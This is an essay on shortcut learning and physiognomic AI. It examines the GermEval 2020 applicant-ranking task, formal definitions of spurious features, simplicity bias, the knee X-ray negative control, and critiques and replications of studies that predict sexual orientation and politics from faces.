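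Sublime (2024) makes a similar argument in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*. Sublime, a computer scientist, objects to the causal meaning that people give to the correlations deep learning finds, but doesn't dispute that the correlations are real and generalise. In medical diagnosis, for example, diseases cause symptoms, but a neural network works from the symptoms to the disease, which Sublime regards as a kind of backward causation. Doctors also reason from symptoms to diseases, though, and Sublime admits that software can sometimes pick up combinations that a doctor would miss. Predicting a cause from its effects is harmless as long as nobody confuses the two. A hospital would be making the mistake that worries Sublime if it treated a fever and assumed it had cured the infection.

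### Ranking applicants by their short answers

GermEval 2020 Task 1 involves no faces, so it tests whether the critics' argument applies to other kinds of data. GermEval is a series of competitions for software that processes German. In December 2019 its organisers invited teams to enter a task called "Prediction of Intellectual Ability and Personality Traits from Text". The data came from 2,595 people who had applied to NORDAKADEMIE, a small private university in Germany, and taken its aptitude test.

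*GermEval 2020 Task 1* (Johannßen, Biemann and colleagues, 2020) explains that the applicants had looked at ambiguous drawings and answered questions such as what the main person was feeling. Each applicant gave 30 answers, averaging about 15 words. One reads, in translation, "The person feels involved in the conversation." Psychologists use such answers to study implicit motives, which are unconscious desires for things like power or achievement. In one half of the competition, teams had to identify these motives in answers from a different group of people. In the other half, which caused the argument, they had to rank the applicants.

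To produce the right answers for the ranking, the organisers put each applicant's school grades and IQ scores on a common scale and added them up:

S = Σ zₖ, where zₖ = (xₖ − mean of k) / (standard deviation of k)

Here xₖ is the applicant's result on measure k, such as the grade in mathematics. An applicant who is below average on most measures can outrank one who is above average on all of them. For example, with five measures, an applicant who scores 2.0 in German, 1.5 on the language part of the IQ test and −0.5 on the other three has a total of 2.0, while an applicant who scores 0.3 on everything has a total of 1.5. Johannßen and colleagues call the ranking "utterly artificial" and note that nobody orders real applicants this way.

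Two teams entered this half. Çöltekin's *Predicting Educational Achievement Using Linear Models* reported the better result, a correlation of .37 with the organisers' ranking, using simple statistical models of short sequences in the text. The other team reached .32. Johannßen and colleagues give their own baseline as .32 in one place and .19 in another. With about 260 applicants in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is roughly .26 to .47, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The system's predictions account for about 14% of the variation in the ranking. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, the system would correctly place an applicant above or below the median about 62% of the time.

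Some of this success is easy to explain without assuming that the answers reveal intelligence or an unconscious desire. The input is a sample of someone's written German, while the target includes their German grade and a test of how well they use language. An applicant who spells badly or has a small vocabulary will probably do worse on both. The applicants also wrote the texts and took the IQ test as parts of the same long aptitude test, so tiredness or lack of effort could have affected both.

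Johannßen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Çöltekin's result indicates the "psychological validity" of implicit motives. Çöltekin's system had no motive labels in this half of the task and only matched text to a ranking. Andrews and colleagues warn against this inference, in which researchers treat a correlation with several possible explanations as evidence for the one they had in mind.

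The target has also had several names. After complaints, the organisers changed "Intellectual Ability and Personality Traits" to "Cognitive and Motivational Style". Çöltekin's title calls it "Educational Achievement". These are three different constructs, and a company interested in measuring one might have no interest in the others. The ranking still consisted of IQ scores and grades, so renaming the target could not change what a model learned from it. Although the ranking contains exact numbers, it is fair to say that the task has nothing definite to predict.

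### The organisers' reply

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote Paullada and colleagues' survey, was among the first to object. On a mailing list for language researchers, Bender called the task "irresponsible/poorly conceived" and asked when and why anyone would want to predict IQ scores or grades from text. The survey cites Bender's critique and argues that, just by setting the task, the organisers suggested without support that short answers contain enough information to predict IQ scores and that an IQ score is a valid and relevant thing to measure about a person.

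The GermEval organisers responded within a day or so with a public statement, in which they conceded that IQ tests are a "questionable instrument" but rejected calls to cancel the task. They wrote that assessment centres already used language software in a crude and unscientific way, and that research could improve it. They said they did not want to automate IQ testing, and pointed out that collecting the texts cost more than a licence for an IQ test. They were interested in how the texts related to IQ and grades, but "a correlation analysis would not make for a good shared task", so they asked for a ranking. That remark supports Paullada and colleagues' account rather well, because the organisers turned an open question about a correlation into a task with right answers to suit a competition.

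Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer (2020) later gave a longer defence in *Ethical considerations of the GermEval20 Task 1*. They agree that "intelligence" is a misleading name for what IQ tests measure, and they call their own earlier use of "cognitive ability" nonsensical. They hope that implicit motives, which they consider less biased, will one day replace IQ scores and grades in selecting applicants. They also argue that public pressure to stop such research would push it into private companies, where outsiders could not check it.

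The last argument deserves some weight, but the task Johannßen and colleagues set doesn't fit their hope of replacing IQ tests. The ranking consists of the same scores they want to replace, so a system that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce any bias in them. They also argue that their data are less prone to racial bias because the university's students are so alike, and offer a photograph of a graduating class as evidence. But a uniform group doesn't make a test fair, because it only reduces the number of people whose scores would show the unfairness.

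Their reply is strongest on how people would use the system. They report that the university rejects about 10% of applicants based on the whole aptitude test, and nobody because of a single part. They therefore at least partly answered Bender's question about purpose, but they didn't answer the question of what the ranking measures.

### Where the critics disagree

These critics agree that a high score can't justify a task, but they disagree about what would. Some think the problem is the data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, as Stark and Hutson quote them, warn that an engineer can easily design a task without understanding "what the task is actually measuring", and a machine can still learn to do it well. This warning doesn't rule out that a better dataset would answer the question. Andrews and colleagues suggest the bite bar, which would make little sense if they thought that no photograph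 of a face could be evidence of anything, although their demand for a biological mechanism is very hard to meet.

Stark and Hutson consider this sort of criticism "necessary but insufficient". They define physiognomic AI as software that infers things like a person's character, capabilities, protected status or future from their physical or behavioural characteristics, and they want lawmakers to abolish it. In their view, cleaner data can't fix it, because computer vision applied to people always infers hidden things from visible ones, as physiognomy did. They include even software that only detects whether a picture contains a face.

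That argument is too broad. A doctor who suspects liver disease because a patient's eyes are yellow also infers something hidden from something visible, and the inference is sound because of what doctors know about jaundice. Stark and Hutson acknowledge that critics will accuse them of lumping harmless technologies together with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic principles. They also describe these systems as "no better at prediction than random number generators", which is hard to reconcile with the above-chance results that Andrews and colleagues and Sublime accept.

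Their moral argument doesn't depend on that claim. If sorting people by their faces is oppressive, it is still oppressive when the sorting is accurate, and software that could reliably identify gay men would be more dangerous than software that guessed. Paullada and colleagues allow for the same point when they quote advice to ask whether a task should be solved before asking whether it can be.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, offers a different reason for rejecting a task outright. It describes some tasks as conceptually impossible because there is no plausible connection between the data and the thing to be predicted, and it gives physiognomic AI as an example. Other tasks are impossible only in practice, for instance because nobody has suitable data. The category of conceptual impossibility works well for predicting someone's honesty from their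 star sign. It is less helpful for faces, because Kosinski and his critics disagree about whether a plausible connection exists. It doesn't quite fit GermEval either, because how people write German is obviously connected to their German grades. The problem there is calling the result intelligence.

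## The case that shortcuts are failures to generalise

A model can take a shortcut even when nobody disputes the target. People agree on what a cow is and can easily recognise one in a good photograph. A network trained on such photographs can still learn to detect grass, because most of the cows stand on it, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues collect similar failures from image recognition, medicine, language and game playing, and argue that they share one underlying problem. Training rewards any rule that gives the right answers on the training examples, and the rule the developers intended is only one of many that do.

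If shortcuts are failures to generalise, a high score on a dubious task may result from an ordinary engineering fault. A classifier that separates gay from straight people by who wears a baseball cap would have the same defect as one that identifies cows by the grass around them.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

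### Rules inside rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets and illustrate them with their network that learned to tell stars from moons by position. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. For example, answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel fails even on the training images, because moons contain white pixels too. The second set contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these, such as memorising each image, fail on new images with the same layout. The third set contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test, such as going by position, by shape or by the number of white pixels. The innermost set contains the intended rule, going by shape, which still works when the stars move to other corners or change size.

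A shortcut is an unintended rule that passes the same-distribution test. A test under new conditions can expose it only if those conditions break it. Changing the size of the stars and moons would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) warns that a shifted test gives a false impression of good generalisation if the shortcut is still present in it. The test of Wang and Kosinski's dating-site classifier on Facebook pictures has this weakness, since someone who wears a baseball cap in one profile picture may well wear one in another.

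The phrase "failure to generalise" is also slightly misleading. Networks trained on photographs will confidently label certain abstract patterns as guitars, so they do apply what they have learned to images quite unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such networks generalise, but in an unintended direction.

### Morgan's Canon

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one accounts for it, a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule to machine learning, arguing that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability, such as understanding a scene, if a shortcut explains the result. They think people are prone to this mistake because people assume a machine that performs like a human must work like one. To check for shortcuts, they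 suggest trying models that can't use the intended features. One such model answered questions about a film without access to it.

The Canon is a sensible rule for assigning the burden of proof, but it can't establish that a model took a shortcut. Pfungst found the signal Hans was using and used it to make him give wrong answers, rather than relying on the thought that a horse probably can't do arithmetic. The Canon also requires the simpler explanation to be adequate, and grooming adequately explains the dating-site results only if grooming alone would produce a similar score.

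The Canon is also harder to apply to faces than to language. Understanding a sentence is a higher ability than spotting a key word in it, but detecting the shape of a jaw is not a notably higher ability than detecting a beard. Kosinski and his critics disagree about which feature the model used, and ranking abilities doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

### A formal definition

Researchers often talk about spurious correlations without defining them formally, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that is short enough to state in full. They split a model's input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and write y for the target. The parts deserve their names if

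z_spurious and y are dependent, given z_core, in training

z_spurious and y are independent, given z_core, in deployment

During training, the spurious feature adds information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but in real use it adds none. A model that relies on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut.

Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Some of these algorithms only check whether one value is lower than another, so stretching the scale unevenly doesn't affect them as long as the values stay in the same order. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the test functions in this way and reran the algorithms, they performed exactly as before. The right answers were therefore unchanged, but the model's R² (roughly, the share of the variation in the answers that its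 predictions explain) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, which was given only measurements that stretching doesn't affect, scored 0.45 on both tests, much lower than the first model on the original functions but about twice as high on the stretched ones.

### A worked example

The definition restricts only the spurious feature, so the core feature's link to the answer could change too. In the simplest case, it stays fixed. Suppose a developer wants to tell cows from camels in blurry photographs, with equal numbers of each. The core feature is the animal's outline, which matches the label only 80% of the time because of the blur, in training and everywhere else. The spurious feature is the background (grass or sand), which matches the label 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time in deployment, where both animals live on the same farms. Among cows, and among camels, outline and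 background are independent.

Let c be +1 if the outline suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel, and let s be the same for the background. Because the features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule lets the model add up their evidence:

log-odds of "cow" = c × ln(0.80/0.20) + s × ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.39c + 2.94s

The weights are ln 4 = 1.39 for the outline and ln 19 = 2.94 for the background. Because the background has the larger weight, the best rule for the training data always predicts the class the background indicates. The outline only changes the probability the model assigns to that class, which is 98.7% when the two features agree and 82.6% when they don't.

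For 1,000 photographs, the results are:

| | Same-distribution test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the background right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the outline right | 40 | 400 |
| Both features wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Score of a model that follows the background | 95% | 50% |
| Score of a model that follows the outline | 80% | 80% |

Training worked as it should here, giving the model the best possible rule for its data. A bigger test set from the same source would only confirm its 95% accuracy. A benchmark would rank it above the model that follows the outline, although in deployment it does no better than chance. Its confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. On the 500 farm photographs where the features disagree, its confidence is still 82.6%, but it classifies only 100 of them correctly.

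Tanaka and colleagues saw the same reversal. Features computed from the order of the values ranked last on the ordinary test for every set of algorithms they studied. But after stretching, these features still gave an R² of at least 0.61 for the algorithms that search by order, while the usual features gave at most 0.23.

### A stricter definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) define core features and shortcuts differently in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. A core feature must sort the examples exactly as the labels do, so the outline, at 80%, would not count. A shortcut is a relation between two features for a given model. The background is a shortcut relative to the outline if the model has a stronger tendency to wrongly separate pairs of photographs that differ only in background than pairs that differ only in outline.

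This definition has the advantage of needing only one set of data, whereas Tanaka and colleagues' requires some knowledge of deployment. But it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a perfect core feature exists, any model that gets some answers right and some wrong has a shortcut relative to it. Roughly, this is because the model's own answers can serve as the shortcut, so even a model that made purely random mistakes would have one.

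The definition also gives odd results when no feature is perfect. In the farm photographs, a model that follows the outline does as well as any model can. Yet on Li and colleagues' measure, which runs from 0 to 1, it has a shortcut bias of 0.32 towards the outline relative to the background, which in those photographs predicts no better than a coin toss. Li and colleagues assume a perfect core feature in their analysis, so this result comes from applying their measure outside its intended setting. But there is no reason to expect a perfect feature in the disputed tasks. Even if faces carry information about politics, a correlation of .22 is far from an exact match. The definition based on training and deployment suits such tasks better.

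### Why training favours easy features

In the example, the background was the better guide during training, so any good learner would have used it. Networks sometimes prefer an easy feature even when it predicts no better than a harder one, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known demonstration by Shah and colleagues from 2020. They joined pictures in pairs, so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to get every answer right, but the networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the vehicle did not change their answers. The 2026 paper uses a different method to measure which features a network has learned, and finds that networks generally do learn the vehicles as well. A network may therefore learn a harder feature without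 using it to choose an answer.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They built artificial data in which the core feature matched the label 90% of the time and a second feature matched it only 85% of the time but was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied on the stronger feature far more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Purely linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were relatively free of the problem.

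Hermann and colleagues got a similar result with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be one reason why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of the picture than the animal. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a related finding in texture-based tasks, where networks can rely on a few coarse patterns although the many fine ones predict better.

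Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a form of data compression. Suppose someone has to send a list of labels to a person who already has the photographs. They can send a rule for guessing the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost in bits is

cost = L + N × H

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and H is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves to send. With few examples, a short and sloppy rule is cheapest. With many, a longer rule pays for itself if it predicts better.

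The example of cows and camels shows how much a shortcut can delay this. Encoding each label takes 1 bit without any rule, 0.72 bits with the outline alone, 0.29 with the background alone, and 0.23 with both. Suppose a rule for reading the outline takes 10,000 bits to describe. If there were no background to use, the rule would save 0.28 bits per photograph and offset the 10,000 bits after about 36,000 photographs. For a model that already uses the background, the rule saves only 0.056 bits per photograph, so it needs about 178,000 photographs. Even then, the model's answers would stay the same, because the outline never outweighs the background.

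Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits, with colour as the easy cue and shape as the harder but more reliable one. They calculated how many examples a network should need before it switches from one feature to another, then trained networks to check. Across all their settings, including one with a cue harder to learn than shape, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory on data built to have separate features, but Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the features of real photographs are rarely so separate. They also found that simplicity bias can help. When the unreliable cue was more complicated than shape, networks trained on less data kept relying on shape.

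How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which scans for the same patterns all over an image, could not have learned to tell stars from moons by position. The usual way of scoring errors during training also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

### Spurious according to whom?

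All of this assumes that somebody knows which feature is the right one. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) questions that assumption. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the word this way. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it doesn't generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or isn't one a human would use (53). Some papers are counted more than once. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what developers want rather than a property of the data.

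Their case is a good one. Night-time brightness and the tides both depend on the moon, so brightness can help predict the tides although it doesn't cause them. Requiring a correlation to generalise doesn't determine whether it is spurious either, because no rule works under all conditions, and papers rarely specify which ones they mean. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives an example in which the task determines which features are spurious. The background is spurious if the task is to tell water birds from land birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify the birds by habitat, the background matters and the birds' features are spurious.

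Even when a shortcut is clearly defined in formal terms, a person still has to decide which cues are irrelevant, and some definitions make this explicit. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies models that follow language instructions, formally defines an "intended policy" that uses the instruction and the relevant parts of the image, and a "shortcut policy" that uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

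*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives reasons not to treat a feature as suspect just because people can't see it. Small changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers first assumed that such networks were reacting to noise. But in 2019 Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on pictures altered in this way, and the networks did well on ordinary pictures, so the invisible patterns must carry real information. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that their network predicted people's politics from patterns too subtle to describe, but that subtlety alone is no reason to call the patterns spurious.

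It also doesn't make them features of the face. Buckner distinguishes signal and noise from a third category, artifacts, which are produced by the method of observation but can still be useful for prediction. A viewer can use a lens flare to locate the light, but the flare is partly a product of the lens. Whether something counts as an artifact still depends on someone's purpose. J.J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and to him they were part of the picture.

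The best reply to the objection concedes that what counts as spurious depends on a purpose. But once a developer has said where they will use a model and what a right answer is there, which rule works better is a matter of fact. In the cow example, suppose that some of the model's future photographs will resemble the training data and the rest will come from the farms. If more than two thirds resemble the training data, following the background gives the higher overall score. Otherwise, following the outline does.

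Sometimes the target leaves little room for choice. Some of the search algorithms that Tanaka and colleagues studied use only the order of the values, regardless of what anyone intends. For less obvious cases, Buckner suggests checking whether quite different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes the thing it is supposed to belong to. Buckner used to get a visual migraine when cycling through a particular German forest on sunny days. The migraine was a perfect sign of the forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

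### Tasks without an intended rule

The reply works only if someone can say what a right answer is. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test under new conditions needs a well-defined intended solution. They give the example of a network trained on photographs and tested on white noise, where the conditions have changed but no answer would be correct.

Many of the disputed tasks are more like the white noise than the stars and moons. If someone moves a star to another corner, everyone can see that it is still a star. But if a company wants to test its honesty detector on portraits from a new source, it has to find out which of the new people are honest, which requires deciding what honesty is. Until it does, there is no intended rule for a shortcut to depart from, and more ratings from strangers would not supply one.

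The GermEval competition has the same difficulty. Suppose a system ranks applicants partly by their spelling. Spelling is relevant if the target is the organisers' sum of grades and IQ scores, which includes the German grade, but it looks like a shortcut if the target is intelligence. The organisers renamed the target without changing the ranking, so whether the system took a shortcut would depend on which name one uses. They could test the system on next year's applicants, and a drop in the correlation would show that it had relied on something temporary. A stable correlation would show that it still predicts the sum, but not that it does so in the right way, because nobody has said what the right way would be.

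Sexual orientation is an intermediate case, because the people in the photographs labelled themselves. Whether beards and baseball caps count as shortcuts depends on which of Wang and Kosinski's claims the classifier is meant to support. They are shortcuts if the claim is that prenatal hormones shape the face. For the claim that photographs put gay people at risk, they are as good as any other feature for as long as they keep predicting the labels.

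Critics who think a task has nothing definite to predict should therefore be careful about saying that a model "only" took a shortcut, because this suggests that there was a proper way to do the task and that a better model might find it. That is true of recognising cows, but critics who suggest it about judging honesty from faces concede the point they dispute.

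## Does above-chance accuracy show that the input carries the trait?

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling at Dartmouth Health trained networks to identify from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 X-rays. Medical Independent (2025) gives an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, so a network shown one abstainer and one beer drinker would pick the abstainer 73% of the time. In Kosinski's study of a million social media pictures, accuracy was 72% for political orientation.

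Hill and his co-authors chose the task because nobody expects a knee X-ray to show whether a patient likes beer. Researchers call this a negative control, a prediction that should fail if the method is sound. It is a good comparison for the face studies because patients can't change how their knee bones look by grooming or choose a flattering X-ray.

These X-rays predict a taste for beer better than chance, but that alone does not show that they carry the trait in every sense of the word. "Carries" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the picture contains some signal, meaning anything that helps predict the label. The second is that the signal lies in the stable structure of the face rather than in grooming, pose or the camera. The third is that this structure and the trait share a biological cause, such as genes or hormones.

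### Clinics, machines and beer

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, such networks often rely on confounders, which are factors that create a correlation between the input and the label because they are linked to both. Examples include differences between X-ray machines and between clinics. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified which clinic an image in the same collection came from with over 95% accuracy. The clinics' patients also differed in their demographics and medical outcomes.

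Suppose that two clinics have equally many patients, and that 60% of patients at the first and 40% at the second avoid beer. A network that detects only the clinic will rate every patient at the first as more likely to abstain. If we draw one abstainer and one drinker at random, the network will rank them correctly 36% of the time and incorrectly 16% of the time. In the other 48% of draws, both patients come from the same clinic, and a random choice will be right half the time. The network's AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. To reach 0.73 this way, the shares would have to be 73% and 27%, a very large difference in drinking habits, so the real network probably combined several cues.

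Hill and his co-authors had only marginal success in removing the cues. If researchers stop a network from using one cue, Hill explains, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Ruling out glasses, then beards, then make-up may therefore not show that a face classifier is free of shortcuts, because it can use a different cue each time.

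Some of the cues may be in the knee itself. Men tend to have larger knees than women, and American men drink more beer than American women. A network that estimated a patient's sex from the size of the bones could therefore predict beer drinking better than chance without recognising any machine or clinic, and it would probably still do so at a new hospital. The X-ray would then contain real information about beer drinking, but only because sex is correlated with both bone size and beer drinking.

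So it is easy to show that some signal exists, and the face studies do show it. Researchers can check this by testing a model on new people whose pictures come from a different source. Wang and Kosinski's classifier of sexual orientation did about as well on Facebook pictures as on those from the dating site, and the model of politics still worked, though less well, on official portraits of politicians. The knee study shows that scores of this size can arise without the kind of link a reader would naturally assume, but it doesn't show that these models relied on a clinic or a similar cue.

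### Eyeshadow, beards and selfies

In dating-site photographs, the obvious confounders are the ways people present themselves. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell audited Wang and Kosinski's study in detail in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They asked 8,000 Americans their sexual orientation, along with 77 yes-or-no questions such as "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?"

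Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a very simple rule on pairs of women, one straight and one lesbian. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one, and otherwise flip a coin. If a share *a* of straight women and a share *b* of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule is right with probability

1/2 + (a − b)/2

Survey answers about eyeshadow were enough to tell which of two women was lesbian and which was straight 63% of the time. The rule was to guess that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and to flip a coin if both or neither did. That accuracy implies a gap of 26 percentage points between the shares of straight and lesbian women who wear eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's classifier got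 71% for women, using one photograph of each.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also looked at height, which is hard to explain by fashion. In their survey, 2% of the lesbians were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5% of the straight women. But guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, because very few women in either group are that tall.

The survey also helps explain differences among the men. Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men have less facial hair because of prenatal hormones. In the survey, straight men were 35% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and 75% more likely among those under 31, but men in their forties showed no such difference. Fashion explains that pattern better than hormones do, since a prenatal effect should not disappear in one age group. Wang and Kosinski also gave a hormonal explanation for straight men's darker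 skin, but straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

For women, the audit comes close to showing that grooming alone would produce a similar score. It doesn't for men, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report no figure comparable to the classifier's 81%. Some of their survey questions also concern habits that may not show in a given photograph, such as ever using make-up or working outdoors. Even when a cue was available, the survey can't show whether the classifier used it.

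Their suggestion about camera angle is more speculative. They noticed that the nostrils are darker in the average straight man's face than in the average gay man's, and that the reverse is true for women. Photographing someone from below makes the nostrils more prominent, the chin larger and the forehead smaller. They inferred that straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women hold it high, and gay people hold it level. The low angle would make straight men's jaws look bigger without any difference in bone. They based this on blended portraits and a few pictures of themselves, and did not measure any angles in the dataset. Andrews and colleagues later wrote that head tilt and camera angle had turned out to be the most powerful signal, a much stronger claim than the audit supports.

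### Kosinski and Wang's reply

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but they think grooming is only part of the explanation, because the outline of the face alone predicted orientation better than chance and they expected their face-recognition network to disregard pose and expression. They say they hope future studies will settle whether faces reveal orientation.

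Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, tested the second point with the same network. From the numbers it produces for a face, he could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time. In 576 test images, he could pick out the heads turned to the right without a mistake. So the network's output retains information about pose and expression, even though the network can recognise a person despite changes in them. The height of the camera also affects the outline of the face, because it changes how large the jaw looks.

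Kosinski and Wang's heat maps show that the classifier focused on the face and ignored the background, but they have a similar limit, because eyeshadow and beards are also on the face. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a comment on the misuse of language about AI, notes that the refried-bean model had heat maps too. A heat map can make a prediction look reasonable even when it has no reasonable basis.

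They also argue that the dating pictures were not unusually revealing, because human judges did no better on them than judges in earlier studies had done on standardised laboratory photographs. The research on human judges is disputed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance once the photographs were well controlled, while *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* counts roughly 22 articles reporting that people beat chance from faces or single features. In an early study, people identified gay men from photographs about 58% of the time, but only 52% of the time from Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted. This evidence about self-presentation weakens the Facebook test, because people choose their own profile pictures, just as they choose their dating pictures.

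### Twenty-five coloured squares

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 new dating photographs from many countries. The models included Wang and Kosinski's type of classifier and a second one that used only the positions of 83 points on the face. Leuner then added a new model that saw each face as a grid of five by five pixels, too blurred to show any features. With one photograph per person, the AUCs were:

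| Input | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a face-recognition network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of 83 facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Grid of 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Predictions of sexual orientation from pictures reduced to 25 squares were as accurate as those from a detailed map of the face. When Leuner reduced each picture to a single square, accuracy was barely better than chance. In the blurred pictures, straight women and gay men had brighter faces. Leuner lists possible reasons, including skin, make-up, professional lighting and how different phones and websites process images.

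The source of the photographs is a serious problem in Leuner's study. All the straight people in it came from one general dating site, but about 90% of the downloaded photographs of gay men and 93% of those of gay women came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. A model could therefore predict orientation partly by recognising the website, much as a network can recognise a clinic from a knee X-ray. Testing the models only on gay and straight users of the general site would show how much this matters.

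The replication also differs from the original in its details. Wang and Kosinski's classifier worked better for men, and Leuner's worked better for women. In the original, the outline of the face predicted at least as well as any other part, but in Leuner's data it was among the worst predictors and the eyes were the best. If both studies had picked up the same effect of hormones on bone, one would expect the same parts of the face to matter. Leuner's sample was younger and more diverse, which may account for some of this, but Leuner's results support the above-chance accuracy more than the hormonal explanation for it.

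Some of Leuner's other tests count against the critics. Straight men had facial hair more often than gay men (57% against 44%), but the classifier did almost as well after Leuner balanced the groups for facial hair. Leuner also balanced the men for glasses, but this tested very little because gay and straight men wore them equally often. Lesbians wore glasses more often than straight women (20% against 4%), but too few straight women wore them for a balanced test.

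Leuner also ran the models on three pairs of portraits that the auditors had made of themselves. Each pair shows the same person looking stereotypically straight in one picture and stereotypically gay in the other. All three models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 512, but the calculation treats every label as an independent coin toss. A model that labeled everyone straight would have produced the same agreement. Six photographs are too few to show that the models are "invariant" to presentation, although a larger version of this experiment could.

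Leuner tested the auditors' guess about camera angle. The up-and-down angle of the head correlated with orientation at only .10 for women and .03 for men, in roughly the direction that the auditors expected. But Leuner had already excluded pictures with an angle of more than ten degrees, which would have removed the clearest cases. The sideways lean of men's heads had a correlation of .16. Leuner rightly calls these correlations weak, but if the angles follow bell curves, a correlation of .16 is enough to be right in about 59% of pairs, compared with 68% for the full classifier on men.

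Photos do carry a signal of sexual orientation, then, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the structure of the face. Leuner reaches the same conclusion. The other study that Kosinski and Wang count as a replication is titled *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). It would help to photograph gay and straight volunteers in a laboratory, without make-up, beards or glasses and with their heads fixed in position, and run the dating-site classifier on those pictures. If its accuracy fell to chance, the classifier must have depended on presentation.

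### Did the students tilt their heads?

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang's laboratory study of political orientation was much closer to this experiment, and its correlation of .22 can't come from eyeshadow or beards. Andrews and colleagues object that the correlation could come from the angle of the head. Liberals in the study appeared to have smaller chins, with their lips and noses shifted downward, and conservatives appeared to have wider jaws and more visible nostrils. If liberals tipped their heads slightly forward, their faces would look like this whatever the shape of their bones.

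Kosinski and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They set the camera level with the participants' eyes and asked everyone to keep their chin at a right angle to their body. They checked that both ears looked the same size and that the chin faced the camera, and later averaged the numbers for each picture with those for its mirror image. But checking the ears and averaging with the mirror image only help with a head that turns or leans to one side. A head tipped forward is still tipped forward in the mirror image, so they had to rely on the instruction and on what the photographer could see to prevent it. They concede that head orientation may have played some role.

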